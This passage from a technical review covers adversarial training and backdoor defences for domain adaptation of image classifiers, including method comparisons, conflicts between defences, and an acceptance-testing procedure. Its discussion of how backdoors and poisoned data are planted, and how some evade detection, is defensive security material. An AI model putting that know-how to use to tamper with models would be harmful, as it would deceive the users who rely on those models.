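Lo and Patel developed ARTUDA after systematically comparing different forms of adversarial training, added in turn to DANN. They trained and tested on VisDA with FGSM, a single-step version of PGD, at a perturbation radius of 3/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.2 | 21.2 |
| Attacked source images | 62.9 | 27.1 |
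| Attacked target images with pseudo-labels | 33.1 | 27.1 |
| Consistency on the target, L1 loss | 56.2 | 15.8 |
| Consistency on the target, L2 loss | 51.3 | 26.0 |
| Consistency on the target, KL loss | 67.1 | 35.0 |
| KL loss, only clean target images aligned with the source | 67.3 | 27.5 |
| KL loss, clean and attacked target images aligned | 73.0 | 39.4 |
| The same in one shared batch (ARTUDA) | 69.0 | 41.4 |

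Like TRADES-U, the consistency variants match the outputs for clean and attacked images and need no target labels. The choice of loss turned out to be critical. Aligning only the clean target images with the source also failed. Lo and Patel conclude that the attacked images need the link to the labelled source too, which gives

$$\mathcal L=L_{CE}(x_s,y_s)+D_{KL}\big(\tilde x_t,[x_t]\big)+L_{DA}(x_s,x_t)+L_{DA}(x_s,\tilde x_t)$$

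where $x_s$ is a source image, $x_t$ and $\tilde x_t$ are a clean target image and its attacked copy, and $L_{DA}$ is DANN's alignment loss. The brackets mean that the clean prediction counts as a constant, so this term pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one and not the other way round.

Adding attacked source images raised accuracy under attack by another 2 to 3 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 10 to 12, so ARTUDA leaves them out. It puts source, clean target and attacked target images in the same batch, so they share batch normalisation statistics. Lo and Patel think this carries some of the source's supervised knowledge over to the target. Sharing the batch raises robustness by 2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.

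FGSM was a weak test for such close choices, since the undefended model had 21.2% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under 20-step PGD. ARTUDA reached 40.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with 13.3% for adversarial training on the source.

The poor result for pseudo-labels contradicts DomainRobust, where the same idea beats ARTUDA on every benchmark except the digits. Lo and Patel blame label noise, but their labels came from a model that was about 73% accurate, so noise alone hardly explains a fall to 33.1%. Their version also aligned only the attacked target images with the source. DomainRobust started from an adapted network, froze its batch normalisation and tuned every method on target labels. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the failure is probably due more to Lo and Patel's implementation than to pseudo-labels in general.

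### Fixed anchors for each class

Consistency training can move clean images towards the wrong class. If an attack pushes an image of a 4 towards the 9s, the model can make its outputs for the clean and attacked images agree by moving the clean 4 there as well. Zhang, Chao and Yan (2020) observed this on digits in *Robustified Domain Adaptation* and designed CURDA to prevent it.

CURDA first trains a robust model on attacked source images, then freezes it and uses its features for source images as anchors. During adaptation, a contrastive loss pulls the clean and attacked versions of each target image towards the anchors of its pseudo-class and away from the other anchors. This loss excludes images with uncertain pseudo-labels, but an additional consistency loss includes them.

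On Amazon→Webcam with the alignment method ADDA, consistency training without anchors raised accuracy under attack from 18.8% to 37.7% but cut clean accuracy from 89.4% to 46.5%. CURDA reached 88.0% on clean images and 86.4% under attack. Leaving out the consistency loss lowered CURDA's accuracy by only a percentage point. ARTUDA, which also has no anchors, avoided a similar drop in clean accuracy on VisDA, perhaps because it holds the clean prediction constant.

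CURDA's robustness figures look suspiciously high, however. Across the six Office tasks, an attack with a radius of about 8/255 lowers its accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points. DART loses 12 points on PACS and 16 on Office-Home under PGD at a quarter of that radius. The only attack used on CURDA was PGD, which reduced the undefended models' accuracy to about zero but may have stalled on the defended ones. AutoAttack would show whether it did, but nobody appears to have run it on CURDA.

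### Copying robust features from ImageNet models

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, looked for a way to reuse robustness from elsewhere without computing adversarial perturbations. They first tried starting adaptation from ImageNet weights that were already robust. This greatly improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy, in one case by almost 20 points.

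Their method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), therefore starts from a mildly robust network and uses strongly robust ImageNet models only as teachers. The teachers do not know the target classes, and their features need not come in the same order as the student's, so RFA copies similarities between images. For a batch of $b$ images, let $Q$ be the matrix of activations in layer $l$, with one row per image. Then $QQ^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of images, and after scaling each row to length one, the loss is

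$$\mathcal L_{RFA}^{\,l}=\frac{1}{b^2}\,\big\|G_{teacher}^{\,l}-G_{student}^{\,l}\big\|_F^2$$

The loss trains the student to treat two images as similar when the teacher does. It requires no labels or adversarial examples and can be added to any adaptation method. The table shows results on VisDA under 20-step PGD with a radius of 3.

| Clean / attacked accuracy (%) | No defence | Robust starting weights | RFA |
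|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 71.3 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 38.2 | 65.3 / 34.1 |
| DAN | 61.8 / 0.0 | 42.2 / 22.1 | 55.7 / 21.6 |
| CDAN | 74.2 / 0.0 | 68.0 / 41.7 | 72.0 / 43.5 |
| JAN | 63.7 / 0.0 | 55.1 / 32.2 | 63.0 / 32.8 |
| MDD | 72.2 / 4.0 | 67.7 / 39.5 | 72.9 / 47.7 |

RFA mainly recovers clean accuracy, by up to 13 points with DAN. Awais and colleagues also describe it as a significant improvement in robustness, but of the five adaptation methods, only MDD gains substantially under attack. With the other four, robust starting weights do about as well as RFA or better. Lo and Patel found that RFA depends heavily on the teachers' training budget and architecture. In their comparison on VisDA, ARTUDA beat RFA under attack by 6.6 points with DANN but by only 0.1 with CDAN.

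### Work since late 2024

Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustDA*, address small devices that meet one new domain after another. The paper appeared online in October 2024. RobustDA freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is added to a weight matrix:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

For a 512 by 512 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 4,096 trainable parameters instead of 262,144. RobustDA uses one adapter for robustness to attacks and a separate one for each new domain, so that training for one goal does not overwrite the other. It switches the robustness adapter off when making pseudo-labels, because robustness tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and keeps only confident labels for adversarial training. It also aligns the target features with a small amount of source data, so it is not source-free.

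Guo and colleagues report that RobustDA improves clean accuracy by an average of 6.34 points and robust accuracy by 11.41 over 14 other methods. Their abstract mentions seven attacks, but both averages come from PGD alone, and three of the 14 methods (Tent, CUA and SHOT) have no defence against attacks. The average gain was 9.62 points on the other six attacks, which they ran only on digits. Retraining was about four times as fast as with methods of similar robustness. Anyone rebuilding RobustDA would need to check how it selects reference images for the alignment, because it is meant to keep those that an attack disturbs least, but the published algorithm, taken literally, keeps those disturbed most.

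*Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (AAAI 2025) uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, to examine how wrong pseudo-labels affect a network. After training on a wrong label, a model that had recognised a desk lamp by its shape can come to rely on the background instead. The proposed method, CAM+SPLR, keeps a frozen copy of the adapted model and penalises the difference between that copy's attention map for the clean image and the map that the model being trained produces for the attacked image. It also refines the pseudo-labels. After each update, it measures the change in loss on labelled source images and uses it to weight the next step on the pseudo-labels.

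On PACS, CAM+SPLR averages 76.7% under PGD at 2/255, which is 3.4 points above DART but well below the 10.2% improvement reported in the abstract. Its lead over DART is larger on VisDA at 8/255, where it reaches 62.1% compared with 55.7%. Label refinement contributes more than the attention maps. On Photo→Sketch at 8/255, accuracy under attack falls from 74.3% to 63.2% without the refinement and to 67.7% without the maps. The paper's main results do not include AutoAttack, and on one VisDA task accuracy is 61.5% under another attack, CW, compared with 66.4% under PGD.

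### What a team with only the source model can use

Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images carries over most directly to source-free adaptation. In DomainRobust, it achieved most of DART's robustness and used source data only to produce the pseudo-labels, which SHOT can produce without source data. SHOT's labels may even be better than DANN's on Office-Home, where SHOT's clean accuracy is usually above DANN's 57.4%. The source-free method of Agarwal and colleagues already trains on pseudo-labelled target images in this way.

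RFA's loss also works without source images, as long as robust ImageNet models are available. Guo and colleagues included RFA with SHOT among their comparisons. In one test on digits, its robust accuracy was about 4 points below that of the other methods. Digits have little in common with the photographs in ImageNet, so it may do better on everyday objects.

Consistency training is also possible if a fixed reference replaces CURDA's source anchors. The reference can be the clean prediction, held constant as in ARTUDA, or a frozen copy of the adapted model, as in TgRA, which is more stable. The attention loss in CAM+SPLR needs only such a frozen copy and the target images, so a team could add it after SHOT.

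The divergence term and the label refinement cannot be used in source-free adaptation, because both require source images during training. Artificial features like the avatar prototypes in T-CPGA might replace source features in the divergence term, but nobody seems to have tried this. A provider who cannot release the whole dataset could share a small sample, which is all RobustDA needs for its alignment.

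## Combining the defences and deciding whether to accept the adapted model

Each defence addresses some threats and relies on something else being sound. The table compares the main defences. For scale, SHOT takes about 15 gradient passes per image. The accuracy changes come from different benchmarks and baselines, so they give only a rough idea of how much accuracy each defence loses and can't be used to rank the defences.

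| Defence | What the user has to trust | Protects against | Extra computation | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptGuard | ImageNet weights, target images | Universal perturbations, ordinary source backdoors | About 450 passes per image | −3.3 points |
| SSDA | Target images, the source model's last layer | Source backdoors (WaNet only partly) | Up to one more SHOT run | Within 0.5 points |
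| DiffAdapt | Source model | Poisoned target images | One more adaptation run | −2 to −4.5 points |
| T-CPGA | CLIP, source model, target images | Uneven classes | A generator, a second classifier and CLIP | +12.3 points over SHOT on uneven data |
| Robust training, two source models | The provider, for both models | Perturbations computed for each image | About 210 passes per image | −0.7 points |
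| Robust training, standard source model only | Robust ImageNet weights, the source model's labels | The same | About the same | −3.1 points |
| DART | Labelled source images, a labelled target sample | The same | Five attack steps per target image at each update | −1.0 point on Office-Home |
| MedBN | Most images in each batch | Malicious inputs in a shared batch | No training | −0.3 to −2.9 points |

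A user who trusts neither the provider nor the supplier of the target images would need several of these defences at once. The studies that the table draws on did not test such combinations, so the conflicts described in the next part are inferences from how the methods work.

### Where the defences conflict

Distilling the source model into a new student discards most of the robustness gained from the provider's adversarial training. AdaptGuard's perturbed copies restore some of it. A user who wants more robustness could start the student from robust ImageNet weights, much as Agarwal and colleagues do when the provider supplies only a standard model.

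Keeping a robust source model requires more trust in the provider. In the two-model handover, the provider supplies both the network that the user deploys, which may contain a backdoor, and the network that labels the images used to train it. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the provider is honest, because the provider trained both.

AdaptGuard and DiffAdapt also work poorly together. By the time DiffAdapt reduces the influence of suspicious classes during adaptation, the student has already learned from the poisoned images at full weight. AdaptGuard trains the student to keep its predictions steady under small changes to any image, which may shrink the difference in noise sensitivity that DiffAdapt relies on.

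DiffAdapt could give a rare class too little weight even without an attacker. Sheng and colleagues weight whole classes by their sensitivity to noise, and a class can be stable just because its objects are easy to recognise. Suppose a rare class has 50 images whose predictions move by 0.05 under noise, and a common class has 800 whose predictions move by 0.20. Weighting by sensitivity then reduces the rare class's share of the total weight from 5.9% to 1.5%.

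Class size may affect sensitivity. If the source model saw few examples of a class, its decision boundary may lie close to them, so noise changes their predictions more and the class gains weight. The average sensitivity is also less reliable for a small class, with a standard error ten times as large for 8 images as for 800. Extra training on rare classes could make up for the training they otherwise lack, but if an attacker has poisoned one of those classes, it would also give the poisoned images more influence.

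### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

It does for some backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, choosing only correctly labelled images of the attacker's target class. They then trained one network normally and another on PGD examples.

| Normal → adversarial training (%) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
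|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 → 98.8 | 0 → 93.4 | 17.2 → 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 → 79.3 | 0 → 48.9 | 64.1 → 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 → 55.5 | 0.1 → 18.4 | 3.9 → 65.4 |

Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to rely on clear patterns instead of faint, brittle ones, and a sticker is a clear pattern that always comes with the same label. This explanation is incomplete, because the success rate of a subtler trigger, which only removed the blue channel from a small area, also rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) questioned the paper's broad framing and suggested the narrower claim that robust models learn triggers more readily when the triggers appear on correctly labelled images.

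The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor also depends on the type of perturbation used. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that training with ordinary pixel perturbations strengthened a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 as the radius grew to 12/255. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values, cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% with 84% clean accuracy. For the whole-image Blended trigger, pixel perturbations of 4/255 reduced the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training worked poorly. Using both kinds together lowered the average success rate over seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but reduced clean accuracy by 13 points.

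Other results on adversarial training are also mixed. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that always worked after normal training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training with PGD. Adversarial training did not lower the ASR of Grond, a backdoor that Xu and Koffas designed to have unremarkable channel norms, although it did raise accuracy under PGD.

In model adaptation, which result applies probably depends on the source of the backdoor. An attacker who poisons unlabelled target images has to put the trigger on images of the target class, the case Weng and colleagues studied. The usual training radius of 4/255 is also within the range where Gao and colleagues saw patch backdoors grow stronger. A user who trains for robustness on target images from an untrusted supplier should therefore test the model with small patches, which the DiffAdapt experiments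 did not include.

If the provider planted the backdoor and the target images are clean, adversarial training seems to help, as it did against the Blended trigger in the AdaptGuard experiments by Sheng and colleagues.

Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training changes which clean-up methods work. Neural Cleanse left a complex watermark backdoor with a success rate of 39.8% in a normally trained ImageNet network, but only 4.0% in an adversarially trained one. Two methods that screen training data became worse at finding poisoned images. However, the attacker had relabelled the poisoned images for the normally trained networks and left the labels correct for the adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

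### Gaps between classes

Adversarial training helps some classes far more than others, even when all classes have equally many images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured this on CIFAR-10:

| Error (%) | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, clean images | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
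| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

The accuracy gap between cats and cars on clean images grows from 9.5 to 28.7 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found that adversarial training tends to widen gaps between classes already present in normally trained models.

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Without an attack, the boundary that minimises total error already makes more errors on the spread-out class. An attacker can move images of both classes towards each other, and the boundary that minimises total error under attack lies closer to the spread-out class. This shift raises clean error for the spread-out class and lowers it for the other.

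More recent models still show the pattern. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, audited 22 public robust models and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger differences in robustness between classes. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. The audit scores each labelled image by the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable wrong class, then averages the scores by class, so it doesn't require running attacks.

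Shah and colleagues treat the score as a certified lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction, but the score depends on a temperature setting that rescales the model's outputs. At a very low temperature, every correctly classified image gets the maximum score of about 1.25, even though the predictions and the perturbations that change them stay the same. The score is therefore more useful for finding weak classes than as a guarantee.

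Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* that, when classes are imbalanced, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. Correcting the training loss for class frequency improved recognition of rare classes and raised average clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.2% to 30.6%.

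Later work has improved on this without solving it. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, train a teacher model on a balanced sample of the data and use it to guide the final model. *TAET* (2025) introduces Balanced Robustness, a measure for long-tailed data. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, still describe high error under attack in rare classes as a problem to solve.

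Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rarer classes larger perturbations during training. If $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ and $K_y$ the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, the radius is

$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}\,\epsilon$$

With class shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, $\alpha=0.1$ and an average radius of 4/255, the three classes get radii of about 3.6/255, 5.5/255 and 6.0/255. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 13.3% to 16.3% for the 80% of classes with the fewest images.

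These methods use true labels. In model adaptation, a rare-class image with a common class's pseudo-label would get the smaller radius. None of the studies in the table of defences tests robustness, class imbalance and source-side attacks together, so a user who needs to address all three has to test the combination directly.

### An acceptance test

The user should set the pass marks before seeing any results, including a minimum for the worst-performing class, and then test the complete system as it will be deployed.

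1. Set aside a random sample of target images before adaptation and label it by hand. Do not use it for training, tuning or choosing between models.
2. Measure clean accuracy for each class, before and after adaptation.
3. Measure attacked accuracy for each class under several attacks. Count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them.
4. Test the cleaning procedure on known backdoors, including types that nobody used to tune it.
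5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with attacks designed by someone who knows the defence.

The sample limits what step 2 can show. If the model classifies a share $\hat a$ of $n$ labelled images correctly, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for its true accuracy, with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 90 of 100 images in a class correct, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%, so a user who requires 85% can't yet be confident that the class passes. With 9 of 10 correct, the interval runs from 60% to 98%, which is too wide to support most decisions. With 65 classes, about three of the intervals will miss the true value by chance, so a borderline failure calls for more labels before the user rejects the model.

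Collecting 100 images of a class that makes up 5% of the data requires labelling about 2,000 random images. Labelling only the images that the model assigns to the class shows how often those assignments are right, but misses every image of the class that the model labels as something else. If labels are scarce, the user should concentrate on the classes where an error would do the most harm and find images to label without using the model, for example through collection records.

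Step 3 needs several attacks because a single attack can fail for a trivial reason. In the long-tail study by Wu and colleagues, rescaling the classifier by class size raised accuracy under PGD from 29% to 39%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 28.2%. When rescaling makes the class scores very small, the probabilities become nearly equal, and PGD keeps pushing the input in one fixed direction instead of towards the easiest wrong class.

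For step 4, the user can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the inherited model, run the whole cleaning procedure on the copy and measure what remains. If the cleaned copy assigns none of 100 triggered images from other classes to the chosen class, that trigger's true success rate is probably below 3%. This tests the procedure and does not show whether the original model was clean. To run the equivalent test for poisoned target data, the user can add a known trigger to some of the adaptation images.

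The planted triggers should vary in kind. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the newest of the five most-used test attacks dates from 2021. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which success against difficult triggers did not guarantee success against easy ones. One defence left BadNets, among the simplest attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%. On ImageNet, only one of the tested defences removed backdoors without ruining accuracy. They also recommend reporting running time and the effect on models with no backdoor, since a user's model may well have none.

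Only about 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such attackers can defeat several existing detectors, including an earlier one from the same group, by making the network represent triggered and clean images similarly.

In step 5, the attack on AdaptGuard is a backdoor built to survive distillation, and the attack on SSDA is a backdoor whose channels have ordinary norms. A supplier who knows DiffAdapt could try to evade it by poisoning only part of a class. In tests of adversarial robustness, the attacker should compute gradients through every part of the defence and average them over any random steps.

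### Why an unknown trigger can remain

A user can also search the finished model for triggers. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs only a few clean images and the model's outputs. It starts from a random trigger of a given type, such as a patch or a blended picture, and changes it step by step to raise a smoothed version of the ASR. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection, but the search covers only the types of trigger that the user specifies.

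A trigger found this way doesn't prove tampering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports working triggers in models that nobody had poisoned, including one with an ASR of 60% in an adversarially trained network. Such a trigger is still a reason to reject the model, since an attacker could find it too.

Testing a model and finding no backdoor proves even less. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels with three 8-bit colour channels has more than $10^{115}$ possible versions, and a model can behave correctly on every patch the user tries but fail on another. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model so that testers can't find it by querying the model. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's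 key. For one family of models, built on random features, the paper proves that even testers who can see all the weights and the training data can't find the backdoor. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a large class of deep networks. The tampered and honestly trained models are statistically so close that nobody could reliably tell them apart by examining their weights, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs. It is not a trigger that sends any image to a chosen class, and the paper does not show that such a trigger could be hidden equally well in a ResNet-50. A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable, so a user who doubts the provider has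 reason to replace the inherited weights even when every test finds nothing.
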